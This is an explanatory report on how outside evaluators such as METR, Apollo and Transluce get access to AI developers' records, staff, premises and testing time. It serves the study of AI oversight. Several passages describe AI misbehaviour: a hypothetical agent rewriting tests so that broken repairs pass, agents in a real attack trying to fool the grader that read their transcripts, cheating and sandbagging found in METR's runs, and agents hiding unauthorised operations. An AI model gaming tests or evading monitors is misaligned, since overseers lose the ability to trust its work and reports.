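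METR's lists start from an incident. Researchers who work on compliance have classified a developer's information more generally. In a compliance review, an outside party checks whether a company follows its own safety framework, the document in which it says how it will manage severe risks. Homewood, Williams and colleagues (2025), in *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks*, distinguish this from an adequacy review, which asks whether the framework and its implementation are good enough. They sort the information that a reviewer might use into four classes. Gomez, Buick and colleagues (2025), in *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function*, adopted these classes and compared their uses and risks:

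| Class | Example | Use | Sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Structural: how the company intends to govern safety | Organisation chart, board minutes | Finding out who is responsible for a decision to release a model | Low, since much of it is public or nearly so |
| Procedural: how policies become working steps | Written procedure for responding to an alarm | Judging whether a safeguard is well designed | Moderate, since an attacker could use the details to get around it |
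| Operational: what people do in practice | Interviews, incident records | Checking whether staff follow the procedure | Medium to high, since it exposes weaknesses and internal communications |
| Technical: the model and the systems around it | Weights, system logs, training procedures | Testing directly how the model and its safeguards behave | Highest, since theft of the weights could enable catastrophic harm |

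Procedural documents can be enough for some reviews. Gomez and colleagues cite METR's review of the gpt-oss experiments, in which METR judged OpenAI's method from documents, without testing the model or receiving its weights. But written procedures are weak evidence of what staff actually do. The credit agency Equifax had risk registers and written incident-response policies before its 2017 data breach, but had left known vulnerabilities unpatched. Gomez and colleagues also cite audits of the Boeing 737 MAX, which found that staff had systematically failed to follow documented procedures.

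The least sensitive classes of information are also the least useful for investigating an incident. Board minutes and procedures show what should have happened, but an investigator needs operational information to learn what the company knew, and mostly technical information to learn why the model misbehaved.

The classes are too coarse to settle a request for access. The technical class includes the weights, training procedures and logs, though a stolen copy of the weights would do far more damage than a stolen log of one failed run. A developer that refused everything "technical" on security grounds would also withhold records it could share fairly safely. Logs appear in both the procedural and the technical class, so a request has to state which logs it means. Gomez and colleagues recommend placing conditions on sensitive access instead of simply granting or refusing it. Their example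 is Apollo Research's work on OpenAI's o3 and o4-mini, for which OpenAI let Apollo read the internal chains of thought for a limited time and at a limited rate.

### Selected, requested and searchable records

Two evaluators who both report "access to internal records" may have had very different chances of finding something the company overlooked or preferred to leave out, depending on whether they or the company chose the records.

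The developer may select the material that auditors see. For METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic shared drafts of its report, including an unredacted one, and other material. Gomez and colleagues add that Anthropic answered questions in writing and in interviews, and filled in a checklist of the assumptions behind its argument. METR relied mainly on these answers and did not inspect most of the sensitive evidence behind them. METR's *Review of the Anthropic Sabotage Risk Report* (2026) concludes that the risk report generally represented its evidence clearly and that more analysis would improve it in places. As with any review of a developer's own report, that judgement covers only the evidence METR received.

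The evaluator may instead request particular records, which the developer finds and hands over. This lets the evaluator follow a lead, but only to records that it knows or guesses to exist. The developer also has to interpret the request. If an evaluator asks for "all incidents involving the sandbox" and the engineers filed an escape under "network problem", the developer may miss it even when searching honestly. An index helps, because an evaluator that first gets a list of every training run, with dates and numbers of transcripts, can at least see what it has not received.

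Records from a company can still support findings that no test of a model could. In November 2026, METR reported that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR used interviews and internal data that Anthropic had provided over about 11 weeks, according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is reportedly rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*.

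An evaluator with searchable records can look through the company's systems without asking for each item. The closest known case is METR's team of six at Anthropic. According to CNA's *Anthropic grants AI evaluator METR employee-level access to its models*, the team has internal tools and systems broadly comparable to those of Anthropic's own risk assessment staff. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) lists what employees may not share with the team: customer data, details of model architecture, and information under attorney-client privilege, which protects confidential communication with lawyers. The privilege exception could especially affect an incident investigation, because if the company's lawyers direct its own inquiry, the most complete account of what the company knew may be privileged.

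Under OpenAI's agreement with METR, OpenAI chose the training run, but METR can search within it. Apollo's access depends more on selection. Apollo will assess, among other claims, whether OpenAI's training gave models an incentive to subvert their developers' intentions. OpenAI's announcement offers it "selected" models, "relevant" training data, and training intervention records, which could show when and why staff changed something in the middle of a run. Sydney Von Arx of the research group Nightingale told NPR that none of the four assessors can search OpenAI's internal Slack, where employees message each other.

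### Tracing a cheating habit to a training run

A hypothetical case shows how much an outside evaluator can learn from each kind of record. A developer's staff use an agent to fix software. The agent reports that all the tests pass, but an engineer discovers that it rewrote the tests and left the bug in place. The company asks an outside evaluator to find out why.

The evaluator starts with access to the model alone. It sets up 200 similar repairs, and the agent rewrites the tests in 24 of them, or 12%. If the company provides nothing more, the evaluator has a reliable rate only for its own tasks.

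Logs of internal use would show the rate of false repairs in the staff's tasks, and that rate might be much lower if most real repairs are easy. The logs might also contain earlier cases that the engineers never noticed. Without them, the evaluator cannot tell how many false repairs the company has had.

The evaluator next gives the same 200 repairs to each of the checkpoints, which the developer saved every 1,000 training steps. The agent rewrites the tests in 2% of the repairs at step 5,000 and in 11% at step 6,000, after which the rate hardly changes. If the developer had provided only the checkpoints from step 6,000 onwards, the habit would seem to have been there from the start, and the evaluator might wrongly blame pre-training. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* plots similar curves for a real model, showing the rates of cheating and of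 other misaligned behaviour over the training of Olmo-7b, an open model.

The checkpoints show when the habit grew, but many things happened in those 1,000 steps, so the evaluator also needs the training transcripts from that period. Using a classifier and some reading, it finds 600 attempts in which the agent rewrote tests. Of these, 570 come from one training environment, a set of exercises in repairing web software. The evaluator could not have identified this environment as a likely source without the transcripts. If it had seen only those the monitor had flagged, it might have blamed another environment because the monitor worked better there.

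It still has to show that training rewarded the cheating. In common forms of reinforcement learning, an attempt becomes more likely if it scores higher than the model's other attempts at the same exercise, so training would not have favoured the cheats, however many there were, unless they outscored the honest attempts. Here, attempts with rewritten tests almost always scored 1, the highest mark, while honest attempts averaged 0.4. The cause is in the grader's code, which runs whatever tests it finds in the agent's folder and never compares them with the originals. An evaluator without the scores could not tell whether training had encouraged the cheating. One with the scores but not the code would know that it had, but could not tell whether the fault affected other environments that use the same grader.

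This is strong evidence, but the developer also added a new batch of programming data at step 5,200, which could explain the increase. An ablation can separate the two explanations. The evaluator restarts from the checkpoint at step 5,000 and repeats the next 1,000 steps without the suspect environment, keeping the new data. The rate at step 6,000 is 3% instead of 11%, so the environment accounts for most of the increase. If the company refuses to provide the training code or computing power, the evaluator can identify only a probable cause.

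The company's documents can also help show whether anyone knew. In the bug tracker, the evaluator finds an entry from the week of step 5,400 that correctly describes the grader's weakness. Someone closed it two days later with the note "discussed, not blocking". An evaluator who had to request documents one by one would probably never have asked for this one, because its title mentions only a slow test server. The entry doesn't show who took part in the discussion, what they understood about the risk or why they let the run continue. If they met and nobody took notes, the evaluator can learn this only from the people who were there.

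## Access to staff and premises

An evaluator who can interview staff would begin with the person who closed that bug report with the words "discussed, not blocking". Suppose she is an engineer who remembers that three people talked about the bug for ten minutes after a meeting. She says they let the run continue because they believed that only one small environment used the faulty grader. She also mentions a spreadsheet of known grader faults that a colleague keeps in his personal folder. The evaluator could not have requested it, because it isn't in any index. It lists eleven other faults, two of them in graders that the company still uses.

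The evaluator now has a reason for the decision and a new record to examine. The evaluator should still check the reason, because people misremember conversations, often in their own favour. The evaluator can question the other two people separately and search that week's version of the code to see how many environments used the grader. If the search finds five, the engineers were mistaken or did not check.

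### What staff can add to records

Outside evaluators already use interviews alongside documents and written answers, as METR (2025) did in its review of Anthropic's 2025 sabotage report. A written answer is precise and easy to quote, but several people may edit it before the evaluator sees it. In an interview, the evaluator can immediately follow up on a vague answer.

Staff can also explain how the company put together the records it handed over. Without such explanations, an evaluator can't tell what counts taken from a dataset represent. In July 2026, three outside researchers spent two days at OpenAI investigating the attack on Hugging Face, and left unsure how the company had constructed its datasets. According to *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), OpenAI invited them back for two days in August to clear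 this up, and later for two more to give them a more complete set of transcripts.

Even complete transcripts can mislead a reader who knows nothing else about the system. The agents in that attack believed that the program scoring their task would read their transcripts to check how they had found the answer, and many worked on ways to fool it. An investigator with only the transcripts might have believed this too. Wijk and colleagues understood that OpenAI had never implemented such a check, which they could have learned only from the company's staff, documents or code.

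Evaluators have to interview staff about some questions because no written record answers them. For example, logs don't record how long a piece of work would have taken without AI. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces a post by Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish, who agreed with many of the conclusions in METR's November report on the company's pace of development but wrote that it is hard to say exactly how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. If the people who did the work all overestimate how much AI helped them, interviewing more of them won't correct the error.

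Time with a team also helps an evaluator find out whether people follow a written rule. Suppose a company requires a second engineer to review every change to a grader, and its records show two approvals for each change. An evaluator who sits with the team can ask an engineer to show how she did her last review, and might learn that close to a deadline the second reviewer approves without opening the file. That gives the evaluator a reason to go back to the records and check how long each second approval took. If 70 out of 100 took less than 15 seconds, the rule provides little protection.

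People may follow rules more carefully while an auditor is watching. This is harder to keep up for four months than for two days, so a long stay gives a better picture of normal practice than a short visit.

### Private, observed and company-selected interviews

In a private interview, only the evaluator and the employee are present, and the company does not learn what the employee said. In an observed interview, someone else from the company also attends, such as a lawyer, a manager or the person who handles relations with evaluators. METR proposed in October 2026 that developers allow private interviews, according to NDTV.

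A company has some good reasons to send an observer to an interview. Engineers talking freely about their work can easily reveal a trade secret, and an observer can stop them, correct a factual mistake or fetch a document. But an employee who thinks her manager ignored an alarm is unlikely to say so in front of someone who might tell him. The company also learns what the evaluator asks and can prepare the next employee for the same questions.

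Private interviews with employees are of limited use if the company chooses whom the evaluator interviews. Suppose 40 people work on monitoring, and three of them know that a manager told the team to ignore a certain alarm. An evaluator who picks ten people at random has a 59% chance of picking at least one of the three. If the company picks the ten and leaves those three out, the chance is zero, even if the interviews are private and the answers are honest. The company might do this unintentionally, by offering its most senior people, who were not present when the manager gave the instruction.

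An evaluator who is free to choose which staff to interview can do better than picking them at random by asking each person who else would know. This only works if the evaluator may also interview the people named.

### Offices, laptops and data centres

Before October 2026, evaluators worked inside the companies only for short periods. Wijk and colleagues, for example, spent six days at OpenAI. Two longer exercises, one at Anthropic and one at OpenAI, took three weeks each. At Anthropic, a METR employee had substantial access to relevant internal systems and could ask staff questions throughout, according to the website 4o4-ai. CNA's *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* reports that from 21 July to 11 August, one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research had access to OpenAI's internal code, documentation and some technical staff. The researchers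 had an escort on site and used company devices that never left the premises.

An escort can save an evaluator time by opening locked doors or introducing the right engineer. The escort also sees whom the evaluator talks to, so even a conversation that nobody overhears isn't fully private.

Physical access has so far meant offices, equipment and internal software. CNA, NDTV and UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* mention all three in covering Anthropic's later arrangement with METR. OpenAI's list of what it opens to assessors consists of models, code, data, documents and conversations. Neither the news reports nor OpenAI's list mentions a visit to a data centre, which houses the computers used to train and run models, though a visit could have taken place without being made public.

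For most questions about how a model behaves, visiting a data centre would add little, because an evaluator can read the relevant logs from an office. A visit could matter for questions about hardware. To judge whether an intruder could walk out with a disk containing the weights, an evaluator has to look at the doors, the guards and the machines. An evaluator also has to look on site to confirm that a developer has declared all its computing power, since an internal dashboard shows only the machines connected to it. If the developer rents the building, the building's owner would also have to agree to the visit.

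### Anthropic's arrangement with METR

Anthropic gave METR's six-person team company hardware, office space and access to internal systems. It announced this on 15 October 2026, after negotiations in which it initially sought more control over what evaluators could publish.

The company also encourages its staff to share information with the METR team as they would with colleagues who work on alignment risks, according to UA.News. An engineer can therefore assume that she may answer the team's questions without checking first, unless the answer falls into an excluded category.

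The exclusions of customer data, privileged information and model architecture (the design of the network itself) are easier to enforce for documents than for conversations. A company can block access to a folder, but an engineer explaining why a training run went wrong has to notice when she starts to describe the architecture, and if she is cautious she may stop well before that point. The CNA, NDTV and UA.News reports do not say whether managers may attend METR's interviews.

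Anthropic says it cannot veto METR's findings on Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, and METR can dispute them publicly as long as it doesn't reveal the redacted content. METR has said its report will describe the limits of its access.

METR is the only evaluator in the highest of three tiers that Anthropic is developing. NDTV describes them as follows:

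| Tier | Access | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| First | Information for a narrow investigation | Only with Anthropic's approval |
| Second | More information | Without approval, but with redactions that the evaluator can publicly challenge |
| Third | Similar to an employee's | Similar to the second tier |

SecureBio is in the first tier. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, after a pilot review of the chapter's predecessor. If it found a serious error, it would need Anthropic's permission to say so publicly. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access and broader publication rights after the review.

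Anthropic is also working with Faculty, the AI business of the consulting firm Accenture, on model evaluations, adversarial testing and tests of whether models behave as intended. Anthropic pays Faculty but not METR. It defended the payment by citing urgency and said that in the long term the money should come from pooled or government sources, according to CNBC (2026).

The tiers make Anthropic's arrangements easier to compare, but "embedded evaluators at Anthropic" could still refer to work on very different terms, so a reader who sees that phrase in a press release also needs to know which tier applies.

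### OpenAI's terms for its four assessors

OpenAI agreed separate terms with each of the four organisations it announced on 16 November. The table sets them beside METR's terms at Anthropic:

| Evaluator | Task and length | Access to staff | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|
| METR at Anthropic | Risks, incidents and safety practices; six people | Anthropic encourages staff to share information as with colleagues | No approval needed; narrow redactions |
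| Apollo Research at OpenAI | Four claims about whether models subvert their developers' intentions and whether anyone could tell; six people, four months | Employees on an approved list; others after Apollo has informed OpenAI | Two reports; OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information |
| METR at OpenAI | Misbehaviour in the largest reinforcement learning run | None specified | After OpenAI has redacted confidential information |
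| Transluce at OpenAI | Quality and coverage of the alignment tests used after training; six weeks | Researchers whom OpenAI has approved | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |
| Goodfire at OpenAI | Monitoring and debugging of training runs, mainly for OpenAI's own researchers | None specified | Findings as the work progresses |

Sydney Von Arx told NPR, in a report that Boise State Public Radio carried, that only two of the four organizations seemed to be really allowed to talk to employees. This fits OpenAI's announcement, as quoted by thezvi, in which OpenAI promises "researchers who can provide context" to Apollo and Transluce but not to METR or Goodfire. Goodfire's staff presumably talk to the researchers they work for. METR might have more difficulty, because it has to interpret an enormous training run and may need someone to explain why staff changed a setting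 halfway through.

In many cases, OpenAI also approves each member of the outside assessment team, according to Mother Jones. A company has to check the background of anyone who will see unreleased models, but the power to approve assessors would also allow it to turn down a persistent critic.

Apollo's terms are the most detailed. If an employee who is not on the approved list approaches the team, Apollo must involve OpenAI before discussing anything of substance. When this rule was criticized, OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the list. That helps when Apollo already knows whom it wants to question, but much less when an employee wants to report a problem without the company knowing.

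Apollo also can't publish information from conversations with staff unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. This helps prevent Apollo from publishing rumours as findings, but it gives OpenAI some control over the use of testimony that no document supports, which is often about who knew what. If OpenAI declines to confirm a statement, Apollo can report the refusal and how it limits the conclusions. When Apollo asks OpenAI to confirm something that only three people knew, OpenAI may be able to work out who talked.

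Apollo's publication terms are fairly close to Anthropic's second tier. OpenAI can't request a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo's position differs more from METR's at Anthropic in scope and access to people. Apollo has four claims to assess and a list of staff it can talk to, while METR can look at Anthropic's practices in general and talk to employees who have been told to treat it as a colleague.

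OpenAI calls these agreements a first phase. It plans for Transluce to carry out a second assessment in early 2027, lasting about eight weeks, with access to more models and to information on how test results affect release decisions. OpenAI has also agreed in principle with METR on a broader examination of its monitoring, but they have not yet settled the scope.

### The dismissals at OpenAI

Around the beginning of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety employees, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face attack, according to KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026), and Korbak had been the company's main technical contact for METR.

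Korbak wrote that OpenAI told him verbally, without giving details, that it was firing him over how he had communicated with METR. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added in a post reproduced in The Indian Express's *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes he was really fired for warning for months that the company was losing its ability to monitor what its agents think. Balesni wrote that OpenAI accused him of speaking too much to outside safety organisations. He took this as an accusation of leaking intellectual property, which he denies. According to the Associated Press's *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks* (2026), the three wrote in a published letter that he had taken care to remove sensitive details from material before sharing it.

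OpenAI says an internal investigation found that all three had broken clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement quoted in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, it said that the breach went beyond what their letter described, that it forgives good-faith mistakes, and that it has never dismissed anyone for raising concerns. It did not say what the three had done, explaining that it generally keeps employment matters private.

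The accounts partly overlap. If an employee tells METR something that OpenAI considers confidential, the company can call it mishandling information while the employee calls it talking to METR. The two sides disagree about whether any of the three employees shared something they had no right to share, and whether that was the real reason for the dismissals. Neither side has published enough for an outsider to decide.

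The effect on other employees doesn't depend much on who is right, because even if the three broke a clear rule, colleagues who don't know what they did can't be sure of avoiding it. According to CNBC, Balesni wrote that former colleagues had told him they were afraid to speak and worried that the company would search their personal phones for messages to outsiders. He is a party to the dispute and was passing on what others had said, so this is weak evidence of how widespread the fear is. But an engineer who has seen the company dismiss METR's main contact has reason to be careful with METR.

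In the earlier example, an evaluator who interviewed ten of 40 people had a 59% chance of reaching one of the three who knew about the ignored alarm. If each of those three has a 50% chance of mentioning it when interviewed, the evaluator's chance of hearing about it falls to 33%. If each has a 20% chance, it falls to 14%. These figures assume that the three decide independently, but a dismissal would frighten all of them at once.

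The evaluator can't easily measure this loss, because a frightened employee can withhold information without refusing the interview or lying. She can say that she doesn't remember, or answer only the question asked. A company whose staff are afraid may therefore look better in interviews than one whose staff complain freely. If 20 engineers offer no criticism at all, the evaluator should consider whether they are afraid to.

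A company can reduce the fear by telling staff in writing what they may share, as Anthropic's instruction partly does. It also helps if auditors interview staff privately and speak to enough people that no answer can be traced to one of them. Korbak, quoted by Boise State Public Radio, thinks embedded auditing will work only if the auditors really have an employee's access and are not there "to do a specific job".

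### The comparison with bank examiners

Anthropic compares METR's position to that of the examiners who work permanently inside the largest banks, much as Amodei did in September. No regulator backs METR, but both jobs let an outsider watch the same team over months and hear about a problem while people are still arguing about it.

Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs objected that the METR team is also too small for the comparison to hold. "Six people cannot audit a frontier AI lab," he told Global Security Mag. He pointed out that large banks have whole teams of resident examiners, who rotate and follow procedures established over decades. Rotation is useful because examiners who share an office with the same people for years may start to adopt their views. Krell expects the METR team to spend most of its capacity keeping up with reports and test results while it also designs its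 own evaluations. He still prefers the arrangement to having none, and thinks Anthropic should add evaluators as its models become more capable.

METR has fewer than 50 full-time staff, according to CNBC, so its six-person team at Anthropic already takes up more than a tenth of its workforce. Six companies signed a voluntary White House accord on independent evaluation in September 2026. METR would struggle to provide a team of the same size for each of them, which would take 36 people.

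As Krell says, six people can't read everything, and bank examiners don't read every transaction either. This limit matters less when the evaluators are looking for a common failure, which a small team can find by sampling. Suppose a developer's staff close 5% of monitoring alarms without reading them. If the evaluators examine 60 alarms chosen at random, they have a 95% chance of finding at least one that was closed unread, whether the developer had 10,000 alarms that year or a million.

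Krell compares the METR team to two auditors who report real problems in the areas they had time to reach. He calls the rest "sampling error dressed up as assurance". That description fits auditors who start with whatever is closest and stop when time runs out, because little can be inferred from their findings about the areas they never reached. Auditors who sample at random can calculate how large the error is likely to be, so the description doesn't fit them.

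Random sampling is unlikely to catch rare events. If staff mishandled one important alarm out of 10,000, a random sample of 60 would have a 0.6% chance of including it. Evaluators are much more likely to hear about that alarm from an engineer who remembers it and is willing to tell them.

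## Time, people and computing budget

An evaluator can learn about a mishandled alarm from an engineer who remembers it only if they talk before the evaluator's access ends. METR spent about 11 weeks on its November 2026 report on Anthropic. Pre-release tests are much shorter, and most documented ones lasted between three working days and three weeks.

### Documented testing windows

miclchen, in *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, collected the testing times that developers and evaluators had published. An AI model did much of the collecting, and miclchen advises readers to check the originals. METR's own report confirms the dates for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, and Charnock and colleagues confirm the short window for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The other rows below depend on miclchen's quotations from system cards and METR's reports.

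| Model and release | Evaluator | Time for testing |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | Most of the work in one week |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days, with an earlier checkpoint |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | Three weeks |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AI Security Institute, Apollo Research | Less than a week |
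| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | Two weeks |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AI Security Institute | 8 days |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | One week, including at least two or three days of attacks on the model |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AI Security Institute | Three working days |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | One week |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days, with two pre-release checkpoints |

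For the later GPT-5.6 Sol, METR (2026) listed what OpenAI had provided but gave no dates. miclchen's table omits every model without a published duration, so it may not be typical of the industry. It does not show windows growing steadily longer.

The EU's code of practice treats at least 20 working days as appropriate for most evaluations. AEF-1, a standard for outside evaluations that METR staff contributed to, describes the same period as often necessary for substantially new systems. None of the tests in the table lasted that long. METR's test of GPT-5 came closest. METR received its first checkpoint of the model on 10 July 2025, 20 working days before the release, and delivered preliminary results on 1 August, after about three weeks of work.

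### Two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max

An evaluator may have the right version of a model for only part of the testing period. METR published a calendar of its work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, an OpenAI model for programming. It received an early checkpoint on 4 November 2025 and a second on 7 November. On 11 November, OpenAI told METR to treat the second as final. On 12 November, OpenAI warned that a bug might have affected that checkpoint and that METR should ideally repeat its tests. METR collected its main results after this warning and sent OpenAI a preliminary report on 14 November. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max System Card* (2025) is dated 18 November.

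The first week was still useful because METR used an early checkpoint to study why runs failed and to make three of its five attempts at each of two very long tasks. But an evaluator who never gets the final version cannot tell how far its results apply to the released model. METR tested only an earlier version of GPT-4.5, and the UK AI Security Institute had an early snapshot of Claude Sonnet 4.5. Repeating some of the tests on the released model would reveal any large difference.

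METR's work on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max also illustrates the steps of an evaluation. During set-up, the evaluator connects its software to the model and asks the developer for background information. METR sent OpenAI a list of questions on 5 November, including whether training had given the model a reason to hide its reasoning. OpenAI answered the most important ones five days later, and METR did not independently verify the answers. METR also found that OpenAI's API lacked a setting that METR's agent software normally used, so each action took more tokens. METR therefore allowed 32 million tokens per attempt, its largest budget up to then.

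Evaluators then try to draw out the model's full ability, a step they call elicitation. Results also depend on the software around the model, so METR tried OpenAI's Codex software and a simple program that condenses the record of earlier work when it gets long. Both appeared to do worse than METR's usual software, but the comparison was incomplete because METR could not run all of them on the same tasks.

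For the main runs, METR gave the model 170 tasks of different lengths and estimated its time horizon at 2 hours 42 minutes, with a 95% confidence interval from 75 minutes to 5 hours 50 minutes. Most of this step is automatic once the software works.

Reading the transcripts changed the result considerably. METR had another AI model check 385 runs for cheating, and it flagged 27. Staff read those and judged that 14 had involved cheating. Counting those 14 runs as successes would have made the estimate about an hour longer. METR also checked 81 transcripts for signs of sandbagging, too few to draw a confident conclusion.

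After running tests, evaluators investigate odd-looking results. METR read many of the early checkpoint's failed runs and found seven tasks with problems, such as ambiguous instructions or missing tools. Without those tasks, the estimate rose to 3 hours 28 minutes. METR also considered assessing whether the model might sabotage work inside OpenAI, but left this out, partly because a convincing answer might have required much deeper collaboration with the company.

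Finally, the developer reviews the report. OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve METR's text. METR published it on 19 November, five days after sending the preliminary version.

### What a one-week window leaves out

Suppose an evaluator has five working days. Set-up takes one day, the main runs take two, and writing the report and getting it through the developer's review take another. That leaves one day for elicitation, reading and follow-up. If the developer replaces the checkpoint on Wednesday, the evaluator has to restart the runs and loses that day.

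When time is short, the evaluator will probably cut follow-up work first, because it can't begin until the initial results are in. Next it will read fewer transcripts, or rely on an AI model's flags without checking them. It will also limit elicitation to methods it already has ready. It will keep the main runs, because they need little human attention and produce the number that everyone expects. A reader of the final report may therefore see a precise score without learning that nobody had time to check for cheating or broken tasks.

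Charnock and colleagues find that even with three weeks, evaluators usually don't have time to design new methods, adapt old ones or repeat failed tests. They can use public benchmarks and basic attacks, which often catch only the obvious problems.

Apollo Research had less than two weeks to test Claude Opus 4.6 before its release on 5 February 2026, receiving one checkpoint on 24 January and another on 26 January. According to Anthropic's system card, as quoted by miclchen, Apollo expected that developing the necessary experiments would take a significant amount of time and gave no formal assessment. Withholding an assessment was more informative than giving a clean score from an inadequate test, but Anthropic released the model without Apollo's assessment.

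Evaluators can do some of the work before a window opens, but this also takes time. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that most of the tasks behind its original time horizon measurements take people eight hours or less, and that frontier models can already complete many of them. METR has been building longer tasks. To find out how long a 20-hour task takes people, an evaluator might have to pay three skilled programmers for a total of 60 hours before any model attempts it. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) concludes that capabilities relevant to AI research are also becoming harder to measure.

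### What longer tests cost the developer

An outside evaluation requires the developer's engineers to set up the connection and answer questions, its security staff to control access, and its lawyers to read the report. Charnock and colleagues note that companies may have few people experienced in this work, and that those people may already be busy. They suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and adopting common standards, so that the two sides spend less time negotiating terms. Both measures would help most when several evaluators arrive at once, as they do before a major release.

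A longer test may also delay the release, which costs the company sales and may let a competitor get ahead. The developer can avoid this by starting the test earlier, but the model may then change considerably before release. The developer could give evaluators an early checkpoint for set-up and elicitation and reserve the last week for testing the final version. That only works if the final version is ready a week before the release, and in METR's two weeks with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max it was not.

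Computing power costs money too, and developers often supply it free. If each of METR's 385 checked runs had used its full budget of 32 million tokens, the total would have been about 12 billion. The model gained only modestly from tokens beyond the first 5 million per attempt, so METR could have cut much of that total with little effect on the score, though it had to run the longer attempts to learn this. Developers can sometimes reduce the number of queries an evaluator needs by giving deeper access to the model.

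### Assessing a company at regular intervals

Some of these problems come from tying the assessment to a release date. In late 2025, METR announced that it would instead assess each company "as an entity" at regular intervals and combine the results into a public assessment of the whole industry. After the first such exercise, in February and March 2026, METR's *Progress Report* (2026) called this approach much more promising for assessing the risks of misalignment than the usual study of one model at its release. There are good reasons to agree, although METR was describing its own work to its supporters.

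Many of the facts that matter for these risks concern the company more than any single model. One monitoring system may cover several models, and the training methods used for one model may be used again for the next. An evaluator can study these once and apply the results to every model they affect. The evaluator can also examine models that the company uses internally and may never release. In thezvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, a comparison that includes Anthropic's internal models puts recent progress at about 1.9 times the earlier rate. With only public models, one could still argue that the rate had hardly changed.

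A company-wide assessment needs far more work than a release test. *Total research transparency would be nice*, a forum post by someone who had just run an assessment of loss-of-control risk at AI companies, describes a "multi-month multi-stakeholder process".

The main objection is that a company can release an important model between two assessments. METR's second exercise ran from August to October 2026, according to its *Our current approach to assessing risks of loss of control*. OpenAI released GPT-5.5 in April and GPT-5.6 Sol in June, between the first exercise and the second, though METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol separately. An assessment's conclusions can also go out of date quickly. In its first exercise, METR judged that agents could not yet hide a large unauthorised operation from a company actively looking for one, but it expected such operations to become more robust within months.

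An evaluator can try to cover the gap with a forecast. In its report on GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR extrapolated from past growth in the time horizons of OpenAI's models and forecast a worst case of 13 hours 25 minutes by April 2026. It concluded that models below about 20 hours were unlikely to pose the catastrophic risks it was studying. GPT-5.6 Sol's standard score of about 11 hours in June 2026 was below that worst case, but the model's cheating made the measurement too unreliable to confirm much. METR had warned that a breakthrough or an unusually large increase in computing power could break the trend.

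METR now does both kinds of work, though its list of published evaluations suggests that release tests have become less frequent. The list shows six evaluations done in partnership with developers for 2025 and two for 2026, up to September.

### Evaluators' money and staff

METR's funding has grown quickly. METR's *New Support Through The Audacious Project* (2024) reports about $17 million for its part of a joint project with the research organisation RAND. In late 2025, METR was looking for about $5 million for each of three main lines of work. In August 2026, it reported about $71 million in commitments for work including risk assessments, incident investigations and tests of monitoring systems. At METR's highest advertised salary of $503,000, that would pay for about 140 person-years of work, before other costs.

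METR's founder, Beth Barnes, told Business Insider that money was available and the main limit was talent, according to Business Standard's *What is METR, the US-based nonprofit evaluating frontier AI systems?* METR had about 35 employees at the time. 金融界's *年薪50万美元都招不到人，AI安全行业陷入人才短缺困境* (2026), a Chinese account of the same interview, adds that Barnes would ideally make the team many times larger. METR did hire people in the first half of 2026, including researchers from leading PhD programmes, and gave some of its contractors full-time jobs.

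Auditors compete with AI developers for staff. In a fundraising post, Barnes explained that companies' safety arguments increasingly depend on details of how they train their models, so METR needs people who might otherwise work for those companies. She wrote that the companies' rapidly rising pay made recruiting harder. Even when METR can match a salary, it can't offer shares because it is a nonprofit. METR also refuses donations from employees of the leading AI companies to protect its independence, which rules out some of the people who would best understand the value of its work.

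Few other organisations can take over when METR is busy. Five evaluators account for all nine releases in the table of testing windows. Two of the five are government bodies, and another, SecureBio, specialises in biology. Better tools may help newcomers. METR has published Hawk, its software for running large numbers of tests, and at least one government unit uses it. Software can shorten the set-up and the main runs, but people still have to decide whether a flagged transcript actually shows cheating.

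Longer windows would also have a downside for evaluators. With so few people available, they could run fewer tests. Five people who test one model for 20 working days put in 100 days of work, as much as they would on four one-week tests.

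## Who sets the scope: the OpenAI and Hugging Face investigation

Three people spent six days at OpenAI's offices investigating the attack on Hugging Face, and they could not choose their own questions. An investigation's scope is the set of questions, dates, models and systems that it may cover. Scope can limit an inquiry even when access is good. An evaluator who receives every transcript from one week, but may not ask about the week before, can't find out whether the trouble began earlier.

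### The attack of July 2026

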